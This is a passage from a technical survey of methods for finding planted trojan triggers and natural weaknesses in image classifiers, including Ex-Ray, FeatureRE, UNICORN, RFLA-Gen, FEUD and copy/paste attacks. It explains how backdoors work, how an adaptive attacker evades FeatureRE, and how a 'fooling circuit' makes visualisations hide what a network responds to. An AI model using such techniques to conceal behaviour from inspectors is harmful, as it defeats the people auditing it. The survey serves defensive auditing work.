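In the second TrojAI round, ABS alone detected 254 of 276 networks with polygon triggers but also flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. Adding Ex-Ray reduced the detections to 198 and the false alarms to 19, raising accuracy from 71% to 88%. Across three rounds and a small set of ImageNet networks, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and up to 30% of the true detections, raising accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points. Part of this gain arose because Liu and colleagues had made ABS very sensitive so that it would miss few triggers. On NIST's hidden networks, where they could tune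 the whole pipeline in advance, Ex-Ray raised the AUC from between 0.55 and 0.82 to about 0.90 in all three rounds.

Discarding false alarms also makes it practical to look for large triggers. Liu and colleagues tested five networks with a trojan that combined features of cars and aeroplanes to produce the label "bird". ABS detected all five but also flagged all 20 clean networks. Ex-Ray cut the false alarms to four and kept all five detections. One of the recovered patterns had recognisable wheels.

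Ex-Ray missed the planted trigger in one trojaned network, where the source and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders. The trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as a natural feature. In a clean network with two almost identical signs, an arbitrary smudge was enough to change the classification from one to the other. The smudge resembled neither sign, so Ex-Ray did not filter out the false alarm.

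### Searching for triggers that are not fixed patches

A fixed mask and pattern cannot represent triggers such as a colour filter or a slight warping, which change almost every pixel by amounts that vary from picture to picture. Between 2022 and 2024, three methods instead trained a neural network to edit the image, and used the suspect model's activations to constrain the search for the trigger.

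In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that triggered images set a small group of neurons to nearly the same values, and that the model then predicts the target class whatever values the other neurons take. The triggered images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of activations. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for an image-editing network and a group of neurons that produce this pattern. The edited images must stay close to the originals, the chosen neurons must vary little across edited images, and the group can contain at most 5% of the neurons. FeatureRE reports a trojan if setting those neurons to their shared values sends more than 80% of images to the target class.

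On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of networks as clean or backdoored when the triggers were colour filters, 93% when they were warping, and 95% when they differed from image to image. K-Arm scored 50%, 73% and 55%, and for filters it classified every network as clean. K-Arm was slightly better for ordinary patches, at 100% against 98%. An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the network to mix the trigger's activations with ordinary ones. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%.

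UNICORN, from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them to a transformed version of the image:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ Δ)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. UNICORN learns both functions along with the mask and pattern, so a colour filter or a warp can become a small change in the right representation. It also requires the resulting image to look similar to the original, and a small share of the activations to produce the target class regardless of which image the rest come from.

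The triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 95.6% of images on average. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, UNICORN's warping trigger worked on almost 100% of images, compared with 62% for Neural Cleanse's. But these figures come from trojaned networks and their true target classes. A search this flexible may also find a working transformation for a class that has no trigger. When Yang and colleagues retested UNICORN on clean networks, it wrongly reported a trojan in about half of the scans, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

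Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, argued that the search should start with the ordinary features, because the clean images give direct evidence about them. FeatureRE and UNICORN instead try to isolate the trigger's features, about which the engineer knows nothing. The paper's method, BTI-DBF, first learns a mask of ordinary features, using the formula that class subspace orthogonalisation later adapted to single classes. It then trains an editing network to change the remaining activations as much as possible while keeping the ordinary ones and the picture itself nearly the same. It needs only one search for the whole model, rather than one for each class.

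Xu and colleagues designed BTI-DBF to help remove trojans or clean up suspicious images, and it is poor at detecting whether a network has a trojan. When Yang and colleagues used it for detection, it reported a trojan in every network. They then added a cut-off to its output. With the more lenient setting, it still flagged every clean CIFAR-10 network. The stricter setting cleared 40% of them but reduced detection of a patch trigger from 72% to 12%.

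Yang and colleagues also found that the older results depend on heavy poisoning. With 5% of the training images poisoned, UNICORN's developers had reported 95% detection of patch triggers, and BTI-DBF's had reported 100%. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, detection fell to 54% for UNICORN and 72% for BTI-DBF.

### What TrojAI found in its clean networks

TrojAI's evaluators also checked whether natural weaknesses were distorting the scores. For each clean network in the first 12 rounds, which included some text models, they counted how many teams' best detectors had misclassified it as trojaned. They considered the network a candidate for a natural vulnerability if at least half had. Reese and colleagues report that 4% to 14% of the clean networks were candidates in most rounds. The second round had only two out of 72, although Liu and colleagues had found natural triggers in many of its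 networks. The teams' best detectors may already have learned to discard such triggers.

To see what the candidates had in common, the evaluators compared their settings with those of 10,000 equally large random groups of clean networks. In the fourth round, only one setting stood out: candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to cause errors. This is surprising because such training was meant to suppress natural triggers, and ABS did raise fewer false alarms in the first round that used it. The pattern did not appear in every round, and many networks with strong adversarial training were not candidates. A false alarm also doesn't prove that a network has a weakness, since the detectors may be unreliable on networks of that kind.

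The evaluators therefore tested for weaknesses directly in round 11, whose networks recognised traffic signs. They optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign or in the background, for both clean and trojaned networks. Large patches in the background nearly always worked, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. The success of small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted polygons, varied much more. Some plain black patches worked on signs too, but optimised ones always worked best.

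The evaluators examined the small patches that worked on more than 80% of images in trojaned networks. Where the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong class as that trigger, and most also looked like it. After the evaluators set aside patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the results for clean and trojaned networks looked alike. Reese and colleagues concluded that accidental patches had not distorted the programme's scores and were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time.

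That conclusion fits adversarially trained networks better than networks in general. In the normally trained VGG16 that Tao and colleagues tested, a tiny accidental patch worked about as reliably as a planted one.

Reese and colleagues also describe a trial on satellite photographs, which looked for natural weaknesses in conditions such as the time of day, the month, the location and the cloud cover. They trained a classifier on about 60 kinds of site, split the images of each kind into two groups by one condition, and compared the error rates p and p′:

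S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here n and n′ are the sizes of the groups and p* is the error rate of the two groups combined. If the classifier gets 60 of 200 morning pictures wrong and 20 of 200 afternoon ones, p* is 0.2 and S is 0.2 / 0.04, or 5. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning scored −14.3 against the rest. The sign only gives the direction of the difference.

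Such a score somewhat exaggerates the evidence because the evaluators tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result. The calculation also assumes the conditions are independent, but the hour a photograph was taken may well depend on where the satellite was. It needs labelled images on both sides of each split, so it can't find a trigger that is absent from all the available images.

### Whether it matters who put the weakness there

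Liu and colleagues argue that a network that tells two similar birds apart will almost inevitably have weaknesses like the junco's beak, so a scanner that flags all of them is useless. People should discard or repair a sabotaged network, but they can often live with a natural weakness if they know about it. Trojaned networks also responded better to repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five trojaned and five clean networks to ignore the triggers they had found, then measured how large a new trigger had to be to work. The average size rose from 19 to 97 pixels in the trojaned networks but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. They call this early evidence, and ten networks are too few to confirm the difference.

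Whether a trigger was planted matters much less to someone who only wants to find failures. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of satellite images that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch at a military base so that the classifier mistakes the base for a school, without tampering with the network. The classifier would make the same mistake if the pitch had been built just for soldiers to play on.

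Ex-Ray and class subspace orthogonalisation both test whether a candidate relies on features found in ordinary images of the target class, and neither detects intent. If a network had linked forks to cicadas by accident, the fork would still look foreign to the class, because clean pictures of cicadas contain no forks. But if a model relies on grass to recognise cows and the engineer's clean pictures show cows in fields, the mask will probably treat grass as an ordinary feature of the class, and the penalty will steer the search away from a real failure. Adding clean pictures of cows on beaches or in barns would make this less likely.

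An engineer looking for both kinds of failure should therefore run the scan with and without the penalty, and have a person look at the candidates that Ex-Ray discards. In the second TrojAI round, discarding them removed 199 false alarms but also missed 56 real trojans. That may suit a service that scans thousands of networks, but someone checking a single network has time to look at a few more pictures.

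## Synthesising features that a person can recognise

Looking at more pictures only helps if the pictures show something recognisable, and a search that simply follows the gradient usually produces noise. Suppose a network's cicada logit has a slope of size 0.002 at each of the 150,528 input numbers, which run from 0 to 1. If the search moves every number by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, the logit rises by about

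150,528 × 0.002 × 0.02 ≈ 6

The fork raised it by the same amount in the dinner-table example. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so a person would hardly notice it. The rise is the sum of many tiny contributions from all over the picture, none of which corresponds to an object. The engineer learns nothing about forks, only that small changes can fool the network, which is true of most networks.

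With a weak prior, such as a mild penalty on noise, the result depends mostly on the network under test, but a person may not be able to tell what it shows. A strong prior, such as an image generator, makes the search return recognisable pictures of objects, but some of what they show may come from the generator. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, call this a key drawback of generators. For example, a generator that draws spoons better than forks might return a spoon when the trigger is a fork. The spoon would still be a useful hint, but an engineer who took it literally would test the wrong object.

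### Visualising what raises a score

Feature visualisation constructs a whole image that makes one part of a network respond as strongly as possible. To visualise class t, the search looks for the image x that maximises

z_t(x) − λ · R(x)

where z_t is the logit and R is a penalty on unnatural images. MMBD also climbs towards a high score, but its user reads off the size of the margin, whereas here the user looks at the picture.

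*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that without a penalty or similar restriction, the images often contain fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. With restrictions, the same search produced exaggerated but recognisable features of boats, cars and horses. Some of the images also contained typical backgrounds that an engineer looking for natural failures would want to see, such as water around the boats.

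Another way to suppress noise is to change what the search adjusts. In the Fourier version, it adjusts the waves that add up to the picture, which range from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes. The usual implementation divides each wave's setting by its frequency to get the wave's strength. If the search raises every setting by the same amount, a wave that repeats 5 times across the picture grows ten times as much as one that repeats 50 times, so fine noise builds up slowly. In the CPPN version, a small pattern-producing network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and the search adjusts the network's weights. Neighbouring pixels have similar coordinates, so they tend to get similar colours, which favours smooth shapes.

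These methods date from about 2017 and 2018, and they work less well on newer networks. Görgün and colleagues found that Fourier-based methods, including a more recent one that adjusts only the positions of the waves, filled the picture with repetitive patterns. VITAL avoids this by adjusting the image until its activations in a few layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. To visualise a class, it uses random photographs of that class as references. The results are easier to understand, but the method is poorly suited to finding triggers, because an image that matches clean photographs of cicadas probably won't contain a trigger such as a fork.

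An engineer can also visualise neurons inside the network. In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues passed validation images through the trojaned network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the second-to-last layer, and measured how much the target's logit rose. They then visualised the ten neurons with the largest average effect. This selection may miss the neuron that responds to the trigger. Suppose a neuron for insect wings has an average activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 towards "cicada", while a neuron for forks has an average activation of 0.01, because forks are rare, and a weight of 2. Doubling the wing neuron's activation raises the logit by 0.1, while doubling the fork neuron's raises it by only 0.02, so the wing neuron ranks higher even though the fork neuron has ten times the weight. Ranking neurons by weight alone would avoid this problem, but it could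 also select neurons that rarely respond to anything.

### Prototype Generation

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) uses a deliberately weak prior. Its search adjusts the pixels directly, starting from random colours. It first changes them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability, then takes 512 steps to raise the target's logit while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. Before each evaluation, it randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image. This favours recognisable shapes, which usually still raise the logit after the image moves, over fragile arrangements of pixels that do not.

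If these random changes are too weak, the image stays noisy, and if they are too strong, it can be attractive but contain little information about the network. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of settings on the goldfish class and chose the one whose image produced activations closest to the average for real goldfish photographs.

They then used the pictures to predict errors in a ResNet-18. The picture for "academic gown" included a face, which was much fainter in the picture for "mortarboard". They predicted that the network would sometimes classify a natural photograph of a mortarboard with a face, but no gown, as an academic gown. They made this prediction before collecting a photograph that showed the error. Accuracy was 92.3% on mortarboards without faces and 70.5% on mortarboards with them, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

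The face in the gown picture was also light-skinned, so the researchers predicted that the network would be less accurate for darker-skinned people in gowns. It was right for 72.5% of the lighter-skinned people and 60% of the darker-skinned people. With about 50 photographs in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so this test is weaker evidence.

Planted triggers were harder to expose. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to find the triggers in the network with the fork trojan, including four secret ones. Tagade and Rumbelow had found that maximising the logit tended to show strong ordinary features and hide subtler ones such as trojans, so they entered a revised method. It replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of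 numbers and ignores their magnitudes. They also added a diversity objective, which rewards a group of images for showing different features of the same class.

Even so, the images tended to show ordinary features instead of the triggers. If a network has learned 20 features of cicadas and the search produces ten different images, the fork trigger may not be in any of them. Tagade and Rumbelow expected the method to need larger groups of images and careful tuning of the diversity weight, which may make it impractical for scanning many classes.

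### Can visualisations be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Their "fooling circuit" works as follows. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. Three more units then compute

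B = max(0, D − k · E)
C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))
A = B + C

where k is a large number. Suppose k is 100, D is 3 and F is 8. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 8, so A copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, B is 3 and C is 0, so A copies the doughnut unit. In normal use, A responds to feathers, but anyone who visualises it sees a doughnut. E has an easy task, because a visualisation starts as noise and looks artificial at every step.

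Geirhos and colleagues altered an Inception-V1 network so that the visualisation of each class showed a different class, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used another method on a ResNet-50, adding units that stay inactive on natural photographs. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical and left accuracy unchanged.

They also tested a network that nobody had manipulated. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this with Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the units, from least to most active, for two inputs. In the first two thirds of Inception-V1, Fourier visualisations were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last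 third.

A visualisation shows where a function has its highest value, which reveals little about the rest of the function. Two networks could both have their highest cicada logit for the same picture of a cicada, even if only one of them also has a high cicada logit for forks. A perfect visualisation would look the same for both. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a network's output from its highest and lowest points is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. The same is true even for much simpler kinds of function.

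Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same limitation, since two models can agree on every test image and still differ on a new one. They also ran the similarity check on their own prototypes. In ResNet-18, the average correlation with a class's typical activations was 0.54 for the prototypes, 0.50 for real photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. Pictures made with the Fourier method, which they tried on three classes, scored between 0.22 and 0.33. They acknowledge that they do not address fooling circuits.

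This check addresses the complaint about unnatural activations, but a high score is not evidence that a picture would reveal a trigger. Pictures score high when they activate similar units to ordinary members of the class. A fork should activate different units from a cicada, so a picture of the fork trigger might well fail the check.

The objection is therefore most serious for someone who wants to show that a network has no hidden triggers. The absence of a fork from the cicada visualisations is weak evidence that forks don't cause errors, and a dishonest supplier could have doctored the images. The objection matters less to someone looking for possible triggers, because anyone can test the fork by showing the network photographs of forks and counting the errors. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with other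 methods.

### Adversarial patches

A whole-image visualisation shows what raises a class's score when nothing else is in the picture. An adversarial patch, a technique from 2017, is closer to a trigger because it has to change the model's label for a photograph that shows something else. The search for a patch starts with a small square of random colours. Each step pastes the square into several photographs at random positions, with random changes such as rotation, and adjusts the square's colours to raise the probability of the target class.

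Unlike the basic Neural Cleanse search, this one fixes the size of the pattern and keeps moving it around, so the pattern has to work anywhere in the picture, as the smiley did. The search also penalises total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while a row that rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 has 0.6. The penalty favours smooth patterns, but a person may not recognise anything in them.

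### Searching inside an image generator

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) kept the moving patch but used an image generator to create it. They used BigGAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator generates an image of a chosen class through a series of blocks, and the discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated ones.

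The search leaves the generator's weights alone and adds a perturbation δ to the activations between its blocks. A small change there can alter the shape or colour of an object, where a small change to the pixels would only add noise. The generator draws a patch, the program pastes it into a photograph, and the classifier returns its probabilities. Every step is differentiable, so the search can follow the gradient from the classifier's output back to δ. It looks for the δ that minimises

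E[ ℓ(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + L_reg(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

Here A is the source photograph x with the patch at position l after a random transformation t. C is the classifier, y is the target class and ℓ is the cross-entropy. E is the average over source photographs, transformations and positions. In practice, the search draws a new random batch of these at each step. The transformations include blurring, noise, rotation and changes of colour and perspective.

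As with Neural Cleanse, the source photographs determine whether the search is for a universal trigger or one tied to a single class. A visualisation of the target class does not depend on the source. Casper and colleagues inferred from patches optimised on Indian elephants that something blue would push the network towards "African elephant", but their visualisations of the two classes did not suggest this. The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured balls, so they tried pasting in a traffic light.

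L_reg always includes the penalty on total variation. It can also include three "disguise" terms, which are meant to make the patch look like a real object that is not the target:

L_reg(a) = λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · L_D(P(a)) + λ₃ · H(C′(P(a))) − λ₄ · ℓ(C′(P(a)), y)

P(a) is the patch alone, enlarged to the size of a full image. L_D is low when the discriminator classifies the patch as a real photograph. C′ is an auxiliary classifier, and H is the entropy of its output probabilities, which is low when C′ strongly favours a single class. The last term has a minus sign, so the search favours patches for which C′ gives the target class a low probability, but no particular object is specified as the disguise.

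A small example shows why it needs both terms that use C′. Suppose C′ has only the classes "spatula", "ladle" and "cicada", the target is "cicada", and both weights are 1. The search minimises H − ℓ, the total shown below.

| Patch | Probabilities | Entropy H | Cross-entropy ℓ for "cicada" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a spatula | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 3.00 | −2.60 |
| Looks like nothing | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
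| Looks like a cicada | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Entropy alone could not separate the spatula from the cicada. The example also shows a bias in these terms, which may push a fork-like patch towards a spatula because ImageNet has no fork class.

Casper and colleagues got more interpretable patches when C′ was a network trained to resist adversarial examples. They also tried two other ways of using the generator. In one, they replaced a square block of its activations so that the generator drew the new feature into a scene it had generated. They then cut out the 10% of pixels that had changed most, which gave a patch that could be any shape. In the other, they changed a quarter of the generator's channels across the whole picture, which altered textures. Square patches generally worked best.

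### What each part of the method contributes

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch search to see which parts mattered. One was the full method. The other six left out the generator, the discriminator term, the entropy term, the cross-entropy term, all three disguise terms, or the generator and all three terms. The last of these is the 2017 adversarial patch. All seven used the total variation penalty and the random transformations, and started from an image produced by the generator.

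For each version, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that were disguised, meaning that the attacked network did not classify the patch alone as the target class. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the probability of the target class.

The 2017 method was the least effective at fooling the network, and only two versions produced a smaller share of disguised patches. Searching through a generator therefore need not weaken the attack, even though it limits the images the search can produce. Among the other versions, some fooled the network more strongly and others disguised their patches more often, so users have to choose the weights according to which matters more to them. Results also varied widely within each version, largely because the network is easier to fool into predicting some target classes than others.

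As a baseline, they pasted shrunken photographs of the target class into scenes. The average probability of that class was only 0.0024, little more than the 0.001 expected from an even guess among 1,000 classes. Crops from the centre of such photographs reached 0.0018. Adding a small cicada to a scene does not make the network classify the image as a cicada, so an effective patch must exploit something more than an ordinary resemblance. However, each patch came out of a search, while the photographs were not selected for their effect, so an exceptional photograph might do far better than the average.

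Casper and colleagues also estimated how realistic the patches looked by measuring how confidently a separate network, Inception-v3, recognised the disguise. The full method and the version without the discriminator term did best, which suggests that the discriminator added little. However, another network's confidence is only a rough substitute for a person's judgement.

Some disguised patches still resembled their target class. One patch for the class "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. But the bird also had some of a pufferfish's pattern and colouring, which may stand out more when the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph. An engineer should therefore look at a patch both enlarged and at the size used in the photograph. Casper and colleagues also warn that even a patch that clearly shows an object may work through hidden patterns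 instead of the object a person sees.

### Training the generator to make many patches

Perturbing the activations requires a separate search for each patch. In 2023, Casper and colleagues introduced a variant, RFLA-Gen, that changes the generator's own weights. Training uses the same loop. The generator draws patches from random numbers, and the program pastes them into photographs and uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that patches in general produce the target class. After one training run, each new set of random numbers gives another patch with very little computation. The patches also looked different from those of the older method, so the two methods can complement each other.

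A team led by Jieun Yun revised the method for the 2024 competition. The revision, RFLA-Gen2, compares the trojaned network with a benign reference model. The idea, as Casper and colleagues describe it, is that planting a trigger can also make the network confuse the target with classes that look like the trigger, even when the trigger itself looks nothing like the target. A network trained to label forks as cicadas, for example, may also give photographs of spatulas and ladles a slightly higher cicada probability than the benign network does. These classes are clues to what the trigger looks like.

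RFLA-Gen2 uses this hint to choose among finished patches:

1. Fine-tune the generator to make patches that produce the target class but do not resemble it.
2. Repeat the training and collect patches from several runs.
3. Rank the patches by how confidently the trojaned network assigns the patched photographs to the target class.
4. For a suspected natural-feature trigger, also check which class the network assigns to the patch itself, and favour patches whose class is among the confused ones.

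In the example, a patch that the network classifies as a spatula would pass the last check, while an equally effective patch that it classifies as a bus would not. The team also compared the patches' latent representations to see how closely they resembled the target. RFLA-Gen2 set a new record in the competition, and the team identified all four secret triggers. However, the comparison needs a suitable benign network. The entrants could use an ordinary ImageNet model, but someone auditing a supplier's private model may have nothing comparable.

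### Captioning a patch and redrawing it

FEUD, short for Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion, is a three-stage method that lets the search produce a rough patch and then improves the picture. Reese and colleagues explain that recovered triggers often have no identifiable features, or combine them in ways a person cannot recognise. FEUD's developers at Carnegie Mellon University expected a diffusion model to pick out the relevant features and redraw them more clearly, because it moves images closer to the realistic ones it learned from.

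It begins by estimating the trigger, much as one would make an adversarial patch. Moore and Shriver's published code uses a patch of 64 by 64 pixels by default. The user supplies five pictures of the target class's most important features, and the search penalises the patch for resembling them. Other terms reduce total variation and increase contrast.

Next, a program called CLIP Interrogator writes a caption for the patch. The caption described a fork on a plate for the fork trojan and a yellow object with a face for the smiley trojan.

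Finally, a diffusion model called OpenJourney redraws the patch, using the patch and the caption as guides. Changing the model's settings gives several versions of the same trigger. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition.

A wrong caption can pull the final picture towards the wrong object. Moore and Shriver list the captions for all the trojans, and those for the style triggers are wrong. Jaguar fur makes the network classify an image as a vizsla, a breed of dog, and the caption describes a dog in the grass with a toy. Elephant skin produces "ice cream", and the caption describes a plate of food with bananas. In both cases the search seems to have found ordinary features of the target class, despite the penalty against them. Both captions are as fluent as the correct one for the fork, so fluency doesn't indicate that a caption is right.

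Reese and colleagues note that FEUD is designed mainly for patch triggers. The redrawing stage also does not use the classifier, so the redrawn picture may no longer fool it. The engineer should paste that picture into clean images and measure its effect again.

Newer generators allow an even stronger prior. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses FLUX, a text-to-image generator, to show what the channels in a classifier's last layers detect. It keeps both networks fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent the text prompt to produce a picture with high "purity", which is the target channel's activation divided by the length of the vector of all channels' activations at the same point. With only two channels, whose activations were 4 and 3, the first channel's purity would be 4 / √(4² + 3²), or 0.8. *ProDG* also generates two pictures for each channel and penalises similarity between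 their features, so that they do not both show the same thing.

ProDG needs no photographs, which helps when the original data are private. However, Borycki and colleagues built it to explain predictions, and it could be less suited to finding triggers because each prompt starts from the name of one of the classifier's classes and a penalty keeps it close to that starting point. If the trigger were a fork and the classifier had no fork class, ProDG would have to reach it from a prompt such as "plate" or "spatula".

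### Choosing a prior and judging the results

The engineer seldom knows what kind of trigger to expect, so it makes sense to try several priors. The table gives a starting point for each kind of trigger the engineer might suspect.

| Suspected trigger | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small abstract symbol | Pixel patch with a mild smoothness penalty | The pattern works but shows nothing recognisable |
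| Familiar object | RFLA-Gen or FEUD | The generator draws a related object |
| Object that generators draw badly | Prototype Generation | Ordinary features of the class hide the trigger |
| Feature that works on one source class | Patches optimised on photographs of that class | Each pair of classes needs its own search |
| Texture or colour over the whole image | A search that can change the whole image | The result shows the target class |

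The advice on textures has the least evidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests of FeatureRE, TABOR classified 53% of the networks correctly when the trigger was a colour filter and 50% when it was a warp, no better than guessing. For their style trojans, Casper and colleagues let TABOR change the whole image and relaxed its penalties. Changing a generator's channels also alters textures, but the 2021 experiments did not apply this to planted triggers. No method in the benchmark or the competition has made style triggers easy for people to recognise.

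One run is not enough, whatever the prior. Casper and colleagues produced 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten with the lowest loss. If each run had an independent 5% chance of showing the trigger, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 40% in ten runs and more than 99% in 100.

However, keeping only the pictures with the lowest losses could discard the right one. The fork trigger is unreliable, so a faithful picture of a fork may well score worse than a meaningless pattern that works 90% of the time. It is safer to group similar pictures, either by the network's latent activations or by eye, and keep the best few from each group. A recognisable object that appears in several independent runs is worth testing even if its loss is mediocre.

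Runs can fail in several ways, each with a different remedy. If the picture is noise or a repeated texture but reliably changes the label, the prior is too weak. If the picture looks convincing but raises the target's probability no more than a random photograph does, either the prior is too strong or the search stopped too early. If the picture shows the target class, the search has found ordinary features, and the engineer can increase the penalty on resemblance to that class or look for features that have less effect on a reference model.

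It is harder to notice when an object comes from the generator rather than the network. An engineer can check by repeating the search for a few other target classes. If forks appear for "cicada", "bucket" and "goose", the generator or the auxiliary classifier is probably biased towards forks. If they appear only for "cicada", they may be a trigger, which the engineer can test with real photographs.

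## Searching for combinations of natural images that cause errors

In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another to cause a misclassification they have predicted. For example, if forks keep appearing in pictures synthesised for the class "cicada", an engineer can cut a fork out of a photograph, paste it into a picture of a goose and check whether the network classifies the result as a cicada. Such attacks also happen outside laboratories. In 2021, Casper and colleagues pointed out that people have inserted small pictures into pornographic images to get them past automatic filters.

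*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives two reasons to search among natural images, besides the risk that synthesised patches work through hidden patterns. People can describe a photograph of a fork more easily than most synthesised patches, and real failures often come from unusual natural objects, or unusual combinations of them, which synthesised patches do not represent.

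It is hard to know which natural image to paste into another to cause an error. The first researchers to try this studied the network, guessed at a weakness and tested the guess by hand.

### Attacks found by hand

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of what an Inception-V1 network responds to. They ran a million ImageNet training images through it and recorded the latent activations at one random position in each image. They then arranged these million lists of numbers on a flat map so that similar lists lay close together, divided the map into cells, and used feature visualisation to draw a picture of the average activations in each cell. To estimate how much a cell supports class t, they computed

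h · ∇z_t

where h is the list of activations and ∇z_t holds the slope of the class's logit for each one. If two activations are 2 and 3, and their slopes are 0.5 and −0.1, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1, or 0.7.

They compared these contributions for two similar classes to see what the network used to tell the classes apart. One picture that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it classified the photograph as "baseball". Another picture, which favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", showed something round and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise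 air tanks.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the model's answer to the target class in about two images out of five, or one in two if the researchers could choose the patch's best corner and size for each image. The researchers also pasted in patches of random noise, because a patch can change the answer just by covering the original object.

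Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for weaknesses one neuron at a time. They studied a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. For each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, they marked the 0.5% of image positions where the neuron was most active. They then searched for a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that picked out the same positions in images whose contents people had labelled. They scored each formula by its intersection over union:

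IoU = positions in both sets / positions in at least one set

If a neuron is active at 100 positions, a formula covers 150, and 50 are in both sets, the score is 50 / 200, or 0.25. The actual scores averaged 0.059 for the best single concept and 0.099 for the best formula of up to ten concepts, so even the long formulas were only rough descriptions.

Mu and Andreas could predict errors from what individual neurons responded to. One neuron that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, so they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the network classified it as a clean room. This worked reliably unless the igloo was too small. Pasting a cradle into a photograph of a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. They seem to have chosen a cradle because it has vertical rails like a fire escape, and one of the neurons responded to both.

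This method cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. If the labelled images contain no forks, no formula can include them. Mu and Andreas also built their formulas step by step and kept only the ten best at each stage, so the search could miss the best formula. More recent work on such explanations includes *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025).

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, marks the regions responsible, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

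log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability of the same description for any neuron. The subtraction favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 10% for these regions and 5% in general, while "splashes of water" has 8% and 0.1%. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores −1.14, so the more specific description is chosen.

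Hernandez and colleagues then looked for neurons whose descriptions mentioned very different things. One responded to animals and vehicles, and strongly influenced the classes "jeep", "hermit crab" and "amphibian" (in ImageNet, an amphibious vehicle). They pasted animals or vehicles into photographs that contained neither, and reached conclusions similar to Mu and Andreas's about how unreliable such neurons make a network. Each attack used only one source photograph, so it shows that an error is possible but not how common it is.

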